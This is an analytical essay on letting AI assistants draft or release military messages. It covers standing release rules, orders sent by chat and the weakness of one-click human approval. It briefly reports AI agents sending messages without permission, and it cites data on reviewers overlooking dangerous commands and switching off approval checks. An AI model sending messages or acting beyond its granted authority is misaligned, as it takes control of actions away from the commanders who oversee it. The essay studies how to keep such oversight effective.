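Messaging software already allows a message to go out without a releaser. Isode says this makes sense when a senior officer has something straightforward to send, or when a message is routine enough not to need a senior officer. In its product, an administrator decides whether a role that cannot release other people's drafts may only draft, may send everything directly, or may do either depending on the message.

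For the mixed setting, the administrator can set the highest precedence that the role may send directly, the subject codes it may use, and the subject codes it may not use. A person in such a role sees "No Releaser" as an option beside the names of the releasers.

A command that gave send-direct rights to an assistant would do better with a list of permitted codes than with a list of forbidden ones. A message on a subject that the administrator never considered would then go to a releaser instead of being sent directly.

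Isode describes people filling these roles. An administrator could presumably assign one to an assistant, since a role amounts to a mailbox with permissions attached. But the limits would then be weak, because whoever composes the message also chooses its precedence and subject code, and the software checks those labels without reading the text. For example, an assistant allowed to send Routine messages under the supply code could write about a planned withdrawal and file the message under supply because the withdrawal needs many trucks. The software would release it. To prevent this, the command would have to set the labels itself.

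### Messages that machines already send

Position reports are the clearest case of military messages that nobody approves one at a time. Aircraft, ships and ground units exchange information in near real time over a data link called Link 16. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000) explains that each unit can transmit its own encrypted location and identity over it. The network divides each twelve-second frame into 1,536 time slots, which its designers assign to units and functions in advance. A slot's function determines which types of message a unit may send in it. An officer could not approve reports at that pace. The authority to send them comes from the network design. In a theatre of operations, the joint interface control officer coordinates the data links, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM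 3115.03 Vol III* (2014).

The trackers that American rescue units carry have a better documented chain of authority. The U.S. Air Force's *Personnel Recovery Friendly Force Tracking Device Control and Authority* (2020) covers devices that work out their position by satellite navigation and transmit it at a set interval, usually a number of seconds. Several offices share control of them:

- Air Combat Command's personnel recovery division approves the devices, and only that division can authorise rescue units to change their programming.
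- Each component command should set the reporting interval for troops on foot, vehicles, aeroplanes and helicopters.
- The combatant command, or the agency that owns the data, decides who may receive it.

An officer uses judgement to set the interval once, and the device then applies it thousands of times. Frequent reports give a more precise track, but they drain the battery and give an enemy more chances to exploit the signal. The Air Force also limits the risk to units receiving these reports by telling them not to rely on the reports to keep aircraft clear of each other or of friendly fire.

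Artillery software sends messages with more serious consequences. Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, describes a target arriving at a corps headquarters, where the system checks it against a priority list and selects a weapon. In his example, the missile's path crosses an air corridor. An operator presses "OK", and the system automatically sends a coordination message to an Army detachment at the air operations centre. Someone there approves or denies the request, and an approved mission goes digitally to the firing unit. Hughes wrote that the optimum system would need no operator at the corps cell. The software had only just finished its first operational test, so his article shows only what the designers planned. The U.S. Army's *Global fires coordination provides multiple strike options for the commander* mentions that users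 of a later version can set "intervention points", presumably where the software stops for a person.

Only some acknowledgements are easy to add to the list of messages an assistant may release. In AR 25-11 the Army distinguished confirmation of delivery, which a communications centre sent to show that a message had arrived, from acknowledgement, which told the originator that the addressee had received and understood it. A machine can confirm delivery, but an assistant that acknowledges an order tells the division that the brigade has understood it, perhaps before anyone there has read it. A one-line reply can therefore be less suitable for automatic release than a long table of fuel figures.

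### Who argues for it

Nobody seems to have argued publicly that AI assistants should release formal messages without approval of each one, so the case has to be made by analogy with the Army's delegations, the permissions in messaging software and the automatic reports. Several writers on military AI make related arguments, mostly about planning and staff work.

In a sponsored post in Breaking Defense (2026), a vendor warned against building twelve AI agents to automate a twelve-step paper approval process. The vendor would first ask whether the process is still necessary. For messaging, that means asking whether a daily report needs a releaser at all, which is a fair question even though the vendor sells AI services. The vendor also wants to strengthen the steps that require human judgement.

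*Agentic Warfare*, hosted by the AI company Scale AI, comes closer to a rule for choosing which messages an assistant may release. It proposes that logistics, planning and combining intelligence can take on more machine support sooner, while lethal or escalatory functions need more human judgement and legal assurance. On that basis, a supporter of standing rules could start with logistics reports, although "support" does not necessarily include sending messages.

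An essay in War on the Rocks connects AI agents with mission command, the practice of planning centrally and leaving execution to subordinates. Its author writes that units have always needed to act when cut off, and that commanders have varied how much authority they delegate. This is only limited support for letting an assistant release messages, because mission command gives authority to an officer on the spot, who can release them himself.

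Other advocates of AI in headquarters keep people more closely involved. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for smaller staffs that use AI agents, with human experts managing the agents and verifying their recommendations. Defense One (2025) reported that the research team's best-performing model placed the agents in continuous feedback loops with people and produced options for the commander to choose from.

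*The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, opposes the broader idea of using autonomous agents as primary drivers, calling it "fundamentally inappropriate for military C2" (command and control). It warns that systems built for speed can escalate a conflict beyond human control, and argues for preserving human judgement and accountability "on matters of consequence". A supporter of standing rules could answer that a fuel report is not such a matter, which is true on most days.

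### A rule for a daily logistics report

Take an invented brigade that reports its fuel, ammunition, water and vehicles to its division every evening. Its commander might sign a rule like this:

| Condition | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Subject | The daily logistics report only, under a supply code that the message system fills in |
| Form | A fixed template of numbers, with no space for remarks |
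| Classification | One level, chosen in advance by the security manager |
| Addressees | The division's logistics section for action; the supporting battalion and two neighbouring brigades for information |
| Precedence | Routine, with no exceptions |
| Data source | Returns that each battalion has confirmed in the logistics database within the past twelve hours |
| Expiry | Thirty days, or sooner if the commander changes or a higher command restricts message traffic |
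| Review | The logistics officer compares each report with the database the next morning and can suspend the rule |

If a report fails any condition, it goes to a releaser as an ordinary draft.

Most of these conditions have precedents in AR 25-11. The Army classed logistic matters as Routine unless they were urgent, listed logistical reports among the messages suited to a fixed address list, and required common reports to follow their templates exactly. The condition about restricted traffic covers a procedure called MINIMIZE. While it was in force, a writer with an important message had to mark the form to show that he had considered the restriction. An assistant could add the mark, but the Army wanted the writer to think about whether the message should be sent under the restriction.

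One such rule saves little time. If a releaser spends two minutes on each report, the brigade gains about twelve hours a year, some of which the logistics officer spends on reviews. The gain would be larger in a headquarters with dozens of regular reports, or at night when the only releaser is asleep.

Suppose the division plans to attack at dawn, and only a few officers know. During the day the brigade's battalions draw three times their usual artillery ammunition and fill every fuel truck. They confirm their returns on time, the figures are right, the template is complete, and every addressee is cleared for reports at this level. The message meets all eight conditions, so the assistant sends it. Clerks in two neighbouring brigades can now see that something large is about to happen. A logistics officer who had sat in the planning meeting would have given the figures to only one person at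 division.

The commander could amend the rule to hold any report in which a figure changes by more than a quarter from the day before. That would catch this message, but it covers only a problem that someone has already thought of. The neighbouring brigades receive the report every evening, so they may also notice when it fails to arrive. The operations officer could instead narrow the address list a week ahead without giving a reason, if he remembers that the rule exists.

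A human releaser might have made the same mistake. The duty officer that evening might not have known about the attack either, and a sergeant with delegated authority over supply messages almost certainly would not have. To that extent, the example counts against delegation in general. But a person might have wondered why the ammunition figure had tripled and telephoned somebody before signing. An assistant could also ask about the figure, but it would have to wait for the answer, and a person would then be approving the message.

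### How far the analogy holds

A position report has a handful of fields, and its designers know what can appear in each. A language model can write almost anything, including a wrong unit designation, as the Louisiana brigade found. The template removes much of this difference. If the assistant can only enter numbers, and the message system checks each one against the database, the output becomes about as predictable as a tracker's.

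But a template filled from a database hardly needs a language model, since an ordinary program can copy the numbers across. The model is useful one step earlier, for turning a battalion's spoken or loosely written report into figures. An error at that step puts a wrong number in the database, so checking the message against the database won't catch it. This is why the example requires each battalion to confirm its own return. Standing release is safest where the language model does least, and the history of automatic reports gives little support for extending it to an assistant that writes free text.

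The second difference is that the Army delegated release to people, according to their rank and position. A sergeant who sends something foolish can lose her authority or face discipline, so she has a reason to hesitate over a strange message. An assistant has no rank or position to lose. A tracker can't be disciplined either, but the Air Force holds people responsible for the device, its programming and its interval, and a command could hold the officer who signs a standing rule responsible in the same way.

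That answer is convincing when the officer could have foreseen what the rule would send, but less so for the report on the eve of the attack, which the officer had no reason to expect when signing the rule three weeks earlier. Ending the rule when the commander changes at least prevents a machine from sending messages on the authority of someone who has left. The limits also need to be in the message system, outside the assistant's control, because AI agents have sometimes sent messages without permission.

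Precedence is the weakest part of the analogy because the Army's own examples show that a message's urgency is a poor guide to the harm it could do. Its examples of Routine messages included plans for projected operations, while its examples of Immediate messages included cancellations that prevent a needless search for an aircraft. If an assistant's only limit were a ban on releasing messages above Routine, it could send those plans but not those cancellations.

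Neither the Army nor Isode relied on precedence alone, since both could also restrict messages by subject. Scale AI's division by function comes closer to measuring consequence, but the report that gave away the attack was a logistics report. A low precedence ceiling also has some merit, because a Routine message on paper could wait until the next working day, which left time to correct it before anyone acted. Electronic delivery removes most of that time, and under AR 25-11 an originator could cancel a sent message only by sending another. A review the next morning can correct a wrong fuel figure, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a correct one to two neighbouring brigades.

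A commander writing a standing rule should check, for each kind of message, that a correction would arrive before anyone acted on an error and that accurate contents could do no damage in the hands of anyone on the address list. Confirmations of delivery pass both tests easily. A daily logistics report passes in a quiet month but may not when operations are near, which is a good reason to have the rule expire after a short time and to suspend it before operations begin. An acknowledgement of an order fails the first test, because the division may start to move as soon as it believes the brigade has understood.

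## The view that chat and fragmentary orders do not fit the scheme

A staff officer can order a battalion to move by typing one line in a chat room, and a commander can do it by radio, without a releaser approving either order. Some people therefore think the debate over whether an AI assistant may draft or release formal messages is about the wrong traffic. Even if a command perfectly enforced a ban on its assistant releasing formal messages, the assistant could still cause a company to move by posting in the right chat room.

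Most of the evidence for this view predates language models and comes from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where American staffs moved much of their work into chat before anyone had written rules for it.

### What chat replaced

The US Navy had approved chat software for its command system by 1994, but sailors used it mainly for technical support until late 2001. Heacox, Moore and colleagues (2004) report in *Real-time Online Communications* that about 2,500 operators used more than 400 chat rooms in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They surveyed 183 Navy chat users in May 2003. Most reported being logged in for at least seven hours a day, six or seven days a week, and on average they followed six conversations at once. Many said they had come to prefer chat to voice for passing information to peers and superiors. Most welcomed the change, though a minority worried about relying on chat too much.

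Three years later Eovito, a Marine captain, studied chat use in all four services for his Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Assessment of Joint Chat Requirements From Current Usage Patterns* (2006), drawing on surveys, interviews and after-action reports. His conference paper, *The Impact of Synchronous Text-Based Chat on Military Command and Control* (2006), describes the main cases, several of which involve orders. In 2004 the Canadian frigate *Toronto*, sailing with an American carrier group, received urgent orders over a coalition chat network to intercept ships, with voice radio as the backup. Its crew boarded 123 ships for the group.

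In one of his cases, a fragmentary order, which is a short order that changes one already in force, was sent by chat. A US Special Forces team in Afghanistan was told by radio to switch on its laptop. It then received the order as text, acknowledged it and discussed the details by typing. The team searched a village, detained two people and found a weapons cache. Its commander thought the team had started much sooner than it could have if the exchange had been by voice.

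Eovito attributes chat's speed partly to the steps it leaves out. To send a radio message, an officer had to draft it, hand it to the radio watch supervisor and wait for an operator to transmit it. A chat user skips these steps, but the text no longer passes through two people who might have noticed a mistake or questioned the sender. Eovito also found that staffs had changed how they worked while their written rules stayed the same.

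These studies show that orders were sent by chat, but not what share of all orders were. The survey covered one service and only the people who chose to answer, and Eovito picked his cases to show the range of uses. The practice has lasted. A 2012 article in a military bulletin, quoted by the document website Public Intelligence, described chat as having "supplanted voice communications" for updating the shared picture of a battle. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* describes software that links the Army's chat systems with those of other services and allies. In April 2025, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025) added a chat abbreviation to the services' common list of short code words.

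### The tactical chat manual

The military was slow to set common rules for chat. StrategyPage (2003) reported that there had been hundreds of chat rooms in Iraq, that discipline sometimes broke down, and that people used to the internet tended to ignore rank. Zuniga (2009) reported in *Warfighter manuals create order out of chaos* that one user had called chat the "wild west" and that the lack of common procedures had caused confusion and delay. In 2009 the Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes procedures for several services, issued a manual, which the Army numbered FM 6-02.73. US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, made the manual compulsory throughout its theatre. A later edition may have changed the details.

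The manual gives every user a name built from a unit and a job. As Public Intelligence explains, a plans officer in the 4th Infantry Division appears as 4ID_OPS_PLANS, and the tactical action officer of the carrier *Enterprise* as CVN65_ENT_TAO. Rooms also have standard names, so that a user watching several can tell which mission each one serves. The manual includes a glossary of abbreviations, such as "canx" for cancel, and calls for agreements between groups of users about keeping records.

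A sample exchange shows how the names and rooms work together. At 03:31:27 a brigade's fire support element, the cell that coordinates artillery, asks for clearance to fire. It posts where the rounds will be fired from, where they will land, the blocks of airspace they will cross and their maximum height. One second later the control and reporting centre, which manages the airspace, replies that it is working on the request. Thirty seconds after the request, the centre posts that all is clear. The brigade acknowledges with a single letter, and about nine minutes later reports the end of the mission.

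Because this is a teaching example, the thirty seconds are the writers' idea of a reasonable pace rather than a measurement. Getting the same clearance by radio or telephone could require calling several agencies, which could take several minutes. If sent as an Immediate message, the request alone could take up to an hour to arrive.

The controller types the clearance and sends it directly to the brigade, so there is no draft for a second person to read or release. The clearance has authority because it comes from the role that controls the airspace, in the chat room where brigades ask for it. The same words would have no authority if a weather forecaster posted them in a chat room for supply.

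The example is a problem for anyone who wants to use an AI assistant only as a drafter. The clearance is a few words long and takes no skill to write. The controller's contribution was to spend half a minute checking that no aircraft would cross the path of the shells. An assistant could produce the same words in a fraction of a second, because they usually follow such a request. If it posted them, it would be giving permission to fire when nobody had checked the airspace.

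### Wrong information in the rooms

Two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, reported by *U.S. News & World Report* and retold by Public Intelligence, show how false information spreads in chat. In the first, a pilot reported vehicles heading for the Kuwaiti border, and the sighting spread widely before it turned out to be a large herd of camels. In the second, someone circulated a radio intercept in which Iraqi soldiers apparently discussed poisonous artillery rounds. Users copied the news from room to room, and soon many were writing that the Iraqis were "loading chemical rounds". An Arabic linguist eventually explained that the translation was wrong and that the rounds had gone bad.

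The errors began with a pilot who misread what he saw and a translator who misread a word, not with chat, and both could have travelled by radio or in a formal report. But copying a message in chat takes almost no effort, and each copy may leave out some of the doubt expressed in the original. Crews of cruisers and destroyers described the same habit to Heacox and colleagues, saying that people passed on rumours without evaluating them properly. An assistant that summarises several chat rooms for an officer could make this worse, because it may treat five copies of one intercept as five separate reports. It could also help if its builders had it trace each claim to the earliest post.

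False orders are rarer in these accounts but more serious. A Marine air control centre in Iraq found wrong grid coordinates and transposed times in its chat rooms. It also once found a mistaken order to launch a mission to recover a downed aircraft and its crew. Eovito, who reports this, doesn't say whether anyone took off.

Chat also lets orders bypass intermediate headquarters. When a higher command posts a task for a brigade, the brigade's battalions may be watching the same room and begin work before the brigade has told them to. Some of the users Eovito surveyed felt that this bypassed the chain of command, while many units used it to move faster. Anyone admitted to the room may act on an instruction posted there, whereas the address list of a formal message determines who receives it.

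### How a fragmentary order gets its authority

Fragmentary orders have firmer rules than chat. The 2014 edition of FM 6-0, the US Army's staff manual, gives them the same five paragraphs as a full operation order: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The writer fills in what has changed and enters "no change" under the rest. A commander can use a fragmentary order to shift a boundary or a start time without reissuing the whole order.

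An oral order takes effect when the commander gives it, and staffs usually follow it with a written version because listeners miss things. A written order needs a signature to authenticate it and make it official. The commander or an authorised representative signs the original, and a representative adds that he signs for the commander. If the commander does not sign, the order shows the commander's name and rank, and a staff officer's signature authenticates it. The headquarters keeps the signed original. STANAG 2014, the NATO agreement on formats for orders, gives allied staffs a common layout, with acknowledgement instructions and authentication near the end, so that a Dutch battalion under a German brigade can find them.

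Authentication resembles the release of a message, since both turn a staff officer's text into the command's. But authentication makes the contents the commander's order, even if the signed paper goes by hand to the next tent. Release only permits a transmission, whatever it contains. A written fragmentary order sent through a message system needs both, and the same officer may give both within a minute. If a releaser sends an unsigned draft order by mistake, the message is still a genuine one from the brigade, but the battalion would be right to ask whether it is an order.

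Acknowledgement requires somebody at the other end to read the text, which neither signature does, and that person may notice a problem. It doesn't prove that the order was right or that the proper person signed it.

The view is too broad where written fragmentary orders are concerned. They have a named signatory and a place in the files, and an assistant can draft one about as easily as it can draft a message. The view is right about oral orders, which nobody drafts or releases in the formal sense. An assistant becomes involved in those when it transcribes what the commander said and produces the written version. If the commander said "hold the ridge until relieved" and the assistant wrote "hold the ridge until 1800", the battalion would have two different orders, and the next shift would read the written one. Someone who heard the commander should check the text before a staff officer authenticates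 it.

### One change of timing in three channels

Suppose a battalion is due to leave at 0430. At 0200, engineers tell the brigade that a bridge on the route will not open until 0515. The brigade operations officer decides to delay the battalion's departure by an hour, to 0530, and asks an assistant to write the change. The assistant writes 0350, which is forty minutes earlier than the original departure time.

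| | Formal message | Written fragmentary order | Line of chat under the operations officer's role name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The releaser, for the brigade | The commander, or a representative who signed for him | The officer, if he read the line and posted it; nobody in particular, if the assistant posted it |
| What the battalion sees | The brigade as originator, with addressees, precedence and official time | The order it changes, the altered paragraphs, the authentication and an instruction to acknowledge | A role name, the room and the text, with a time if the software adds one |
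| How the brigade corrects it | Sends another message that cancels or amends the original | Issues a further fragmentary order | Posts a new line, then looks for copies in other rooms |

If the text is sent as a formal message, it goes to the releaser first. He may catch the error if he knows about the bridge. If he doesn't, he sees a tidy message with a plausible time. Suppose he releases it at 0210 with Immediate precedence, and it arrives within the one-hour objective. If somebody spots the mistake at 0320, a correction sent the same way might not arrive until 0420, half an hour after the battalion has left. In practice the operations officer would telephone the correction first and then send it in writing.

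The fragmentary order gives its readers more information. Its situation paragraph should include the bridge's closure until 0515, which makes a departure at 0350 look odd. The officer who signs the order might notice, and so might the battalion's operations officer when he reads it to acknowledge it. Either could miss it, since a tired officer can acknowledge an order at two in the morning without comparing its paragraphs. If the assistant leaves out the bridge closure because nobody asked for a reason, neither officer will have that clue.

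In chat, the line appears at 0201. The battalion's companies see it when its headquarters does, and one company commander starts waking his drivers. If the operations officer is watching, he can post the right time at 0202, long before either of the other channels would have delivered the mistake. But the wrong line stays in the room unless someone can delete it. Another user may have copied it into a movement control room, and the company commander who read it may have left his screen to find the drivers. Chat allows the fastest correction of the three channels, but it gives the least assurance that everyone who saw the error has also seen the correction.

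A defender of the old scheme can say that an officer who reads the assistant's line and posts it himself has drafted and released a very short message, as a commander may do with his own messages. This is a fair answer, and it covers most of the chat in Eovito's cases. The terms "drafting" and "releasing" still apply, but the message does not get a separate check.

The definitions help much less when the assistant has access to the officer's account and posts the line itself. Someone gave it that access, perhaps weeks earlier, but no one approved 0350. The battalion cannot tell whether the officer or the assistant posted the line, because the same role name appears in the same room in both cases. A commander who has ruled only on formal messages has not addressed this case, which is the strongest point in favour of the view.

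### The controls that chat already has

Defenders of chat can answer that a room full of experienced people is itself a check, since twenty users may see a line within seconds of its posting, while a releaser is only one reader. Units have also put watch officers in charge of what goes into a room. In a Marine unit in Afghanistan, the senior watch officer used the main chat room to post reports of troops under fire, and the staff worked out air support there or in private conversations.

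Eovito describes a case of false authority on the amphibious ship *Iwo Jima*. Users were flooding the chat rooms with requests for information in the names of higher headquarters. A watch officer looked up their profiles, telephoned them, and found that they were junior personnel collecting material for briefings, usually material that somebody had already passed.

That control depends on a person answering the telephone. If an assistant had made the requests, the officer would have needed to know who was responsible for it, and he might not have been able to tell from its role name. But an assistant might have made the requests unnecessary, since it can look up what has already been posted without giving anyone an instruction.

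Watch officers also have limited attention. Eovito cites an experiment on controlling Tomahawk missiles in which researchers repeatedly told subjects that redirecting missiles was their main task, yet many fixed on the chat window and answered every query there first. An assistant that posts quickly and often would draw on the same attention that watch officers need to catch its mistakes.

A read-back, in which the recipient repeats the important details, would probably have caught the wrong departure time. The battalion would have posted "leaving 0350", and the operations officer would have had a second chance to notice the error. Users like chat partly because it does without read-backs. The text is already on the screen, so nobody has to repeat a grid reference to make sure it was heard correctly. A read-back in chat would instead test whether the sender meant what he posted. The single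 letter in the manual's fire exchange doesn't test this, because it would look the same whatever the clearance said. A read-back that the recipient's assistant wrote by copying the line wouldn't help either.

Confirmation by voice is stronger but gives up the speed that made chat attractive. In another of the manual's examples, the operator of a Predator drone saw a man on a roof that troops had already searched, and used chat to alert their headquarters. The headquarters checked that he was not one of its own men and then directed the troops to him by voice. A command could likewise let an assistant post information in chat but require an officer to speak any order that moves troops or permits fire. But voice is not always available. Some bases in Afghanistan had two telephone lines and relied on chat because it worked when little else did.

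Many of the gaps in 2003 were in the software. Users who lost the connection also lost the conversation, which worried 80 percent of the people Heacox and colleagues surveyed. More than half were also concerned about seeing what others had written before they joined a room (58 percent), authenticating the people in it (56 percent) and logging what they wrote (54 percent). About a fifth used an unapproved program, presumably because it kept logs and showed times. Respondents also complained of orders given in "whisper" mode, a private exchange inside a room, and of users who whispered something and then forgot to tell others who needed to know. Others in the room can't check a whispered order. A watch officer wouldn't see what an assistant whispered, so commands have good reason to deny it permission to whisper.

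These controls make chat more disciplined than its reputation suggests. But all of them except voice confirmation begin after the line has been sent, and they work best on errors that look strange to somebody in the room. The camels went unnoticed because people expected to see vehicles near the border.

### A separate role name for the assistant

One remedy is to give the assistant its own name. The manual's convention already combines a unit and a job, so a brigade's assistant could appear as something like 1BDE_OPS_AI, beside the officer's 1BDE_OPS. The battalion would then know, before acting, that a machine had posted the new departure time.

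The assistant's name is more useful if permissions are attached to it. An administrator could let the assistant read the fires room but not post there, and let it post in the supply room but not whisper. The command could also rule that nothing posted under the assistant's name is an order until an officer repeats it under his own. In the bridge example, the assistant would post 0350 as a proposed time. The operations officer would have to post "leave at 0530" himself, and would probably notice the difference as he typed. This takes a few seconds, which hardly matters when a movement order goes out two hours ahead. A clearance to fire is more urgent, but the controller has to check the airspace anyway and can type the result himself.

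A label has limits. An officer can paste the assistant's text into his own account, as he might paste a colleague's, and the battalion will see only his name. That is acceptable if he has read the text, because he is then answerable for it. Recipients may also stop noticing the suffix after a few weeks of correct posts, or companies may begin preparing as soon as a proposed time appears, just as battalions already begin before hearing from their brigade. A role name, with or without a suffix, also does not identify a person. Eovito notes that it was hard to know who was behind the functional names in a room, and that users sometimes shared accounts or failed to log out. A brigade that creates a name for its assistant should therefore display the name and telephone number of the officer responsible for it on each shift where everyone in the room can see them.

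## Whether one-click release still checks the message

Under one-click release, an officer can approve a finished draft with a single action on a screen. Other people can see from the officer's name beside the message whom to telephone, but not whether the officer read it. Some critics think this procedure keeps the form of release but loses the check. The officer still gives the message the command's authority and still answers for it, but in practice nobody may have examined it.

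This claim is about how people behave, so experiments can test it, but few researchers seem to have done so with military messages. The nearest evidence comes from doctors, programmers, cadets and an emergency office in Hawaii.

### The case against one-click release

When people wrote every message, the effort of writing limited how many reached the releaser. A staff officer who needed twenty minutes to write a report would first consider whether anyone wanted it. With an assistant, she has less reason to consider this, so the releaser receives more drafts.

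Drafts are also harder to judge at a glance when an AI assistant writes them. An experienced releaser learns to look for the gaps and vague phrases that an unsure drafter leaves, but the wrong passages in the Louisiana brigade's drafts had neither.

A releaser can also approve a message of any length in a second, while reading it takes a minute or more. Rejecting it takes longest, because he must work out what is wrong, write a comment and review the corrected draft. Most drafts are sound, so an officer who approves them unread will usually be right, and each good outcome makes it easier to approve the next one unread.

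Critics can also argue that having an officer approve messages without reading them may be worse than having no check at all. A division would treat a brigade's reports with care if the brigade said nobody had read them, but it has less reason to if it believes an officer approved each one. When a report turns out to be wrong, investigators will trace it to the officer who released it, even if his command sent him more drafts than anyone could read.

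### An illustrative watch

This example uses invented figures to show how message volume and attention interact. Suppose a releaser on a 12-hour watch needs 90 seconds to read a draft properly, and 5 percent of drafts contain a serious error, such as a wrong time or place.

| Drafts in the watch | Reading time | Drafts with a serious error | Errors sent if he catches 80% | Errors sent if he catches 40% |
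|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 hours | 6 | About 1 | About 4 |
| 600 | 15 hours | 30 | 6 | 18 |

Just reading 600 drafts takes three hours longer than the watch. If the releaser can still spare only three hours for reading, he has 18 seconds per draft and will probably catch fewer errors. The extra drafts move the command from the top row to the bottom row, and a lower catch rate moves it from the 80 percent column towards the 40 percent column. At 40 percent, five times as many drafts produce about fifteen times as many errors in sent messages.

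A more accurate assistant would help, though perhaps by less than its error rate suggests. If 1 percent of the 600 drafts contained a serious error, there would be six to find. But a releaser who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people wrongly accepted a machine's advice more often when the machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the releaser caught only a tenth of the six errors, about five would go out, nearly as many as an alert releaser would miss with the worse assistant.

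There seems to be no published error rate for military drafts, but 5 percent is not an extreme guess. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44 percent of those who used AI to write up consultations said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of the documents. About half of the users considered the errors minor or insignificant.

### Doctors who reviewed drafts with planted errors

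Some American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients, which a doctor then edits and sends. This is closer to releasing a military message than most office work is, because a busy professional receives a finished text and takes responsibility for it.

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers examined whether the doctors had removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

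Thirteen to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that all but one of them sent at least one reply containing an error. If the range applies to each error separately, the doctors caught 25 to 35 percent of the errors, a lower rate than in the table's pessimistic column. At a catch rate of 30 percent, 21 of the 30 errors in the busy watch would go out.

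The sample was small, and the doctors may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient depended on the replies. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which often reminded the doctors that a draft could be wrong. A releaser would encounter errors less often. He might also know less about the subject than a doctor knows about medicine, unless he had sat in the planning meeting.

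Other medical evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The task was probably easier, since a person who dictated a note knows what it should say. Good review also takes time. In one simulation that the paper covers, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that pace, a releaser would need 9 hours for 120 drafts and 45 hours for 600.

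According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is absent. If an assistant leaves out the operations section's condition that the convoy clear the bridge by six, the rest of the message is still correct, and a releaser who did not take part in the discussion has no reason to question it.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4 percent of the AI-drafted replies to patients. They did not simply accept every draft, but the low rate does not show that they would find a mistake in a draft they chose to send. A military releaser with a queue of messages also has less freedom to discard a draft and start again.

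### Programmers who approve commands

AI coding tools provide evidence about people who approve things many times a day. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests and describes how people stop paying attention as the requests accumulate. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

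A high approval rate proves little by itself, because if 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless, because only the displayed text had changed.

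The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. A releaser who caught 13.6 percent of errors would miss 26 of the 30 errors in the busy watch.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. An officer who releases a message in his commander's name has stronger reasons to be careful, but the errors he must catch can be harder to see. A clearly dangerous command can alarm a competent programmer on sight, while a departure time of 0350 looks as reasonable as the correct 0530.

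Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the assistant presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may prefer another approach, so the gap is not a measure of attention alone. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a releaser would read an occasional operation order more closely than the fortieth supply report of the night.

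Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or the approval prompts for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A releaser normally cannot change his own permissions, but he can ask an administrator to let more messages go out without his approval. A command that receives many such requests should suspect that its releasers have more messages to approve than they can read.

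### Cadets, the public and a war game

Experiments closer to military work have produced better results, though with a simpler task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. They had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

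People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most willing to change their answers on its advice. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, people with the least background in AI switched 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25 percent among people with more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. These rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance on the AI, not error. A short introductory course might therefore make releasers more confident in an assistant without teaching them enough to doubt it.

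Three years after the original survey, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. On the easier images, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for background.

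The cadets resisted bad advice more than nine times in ten, which is the best experimental evidence that defenders of one-click release have. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the AI or analyst had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still under way.

But the cadets in this experiment had already given an answer before receiving the advice, and had three features to compare with a guide. A releaser opens a finished message, often without having formed his own answer. The experiment also could not test omissions, where people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The participants were student volunteers, not tired officers on watch. In the same trials, both groups failed to switch to correct advice about 45 percent of the time. The researchers note that this may reflect confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of the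 advice, but a releaser who behaved similarly would delay good messages.

Trained crews in combat have also relied too much on automation. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. The established practice was to favour the automatic settings.

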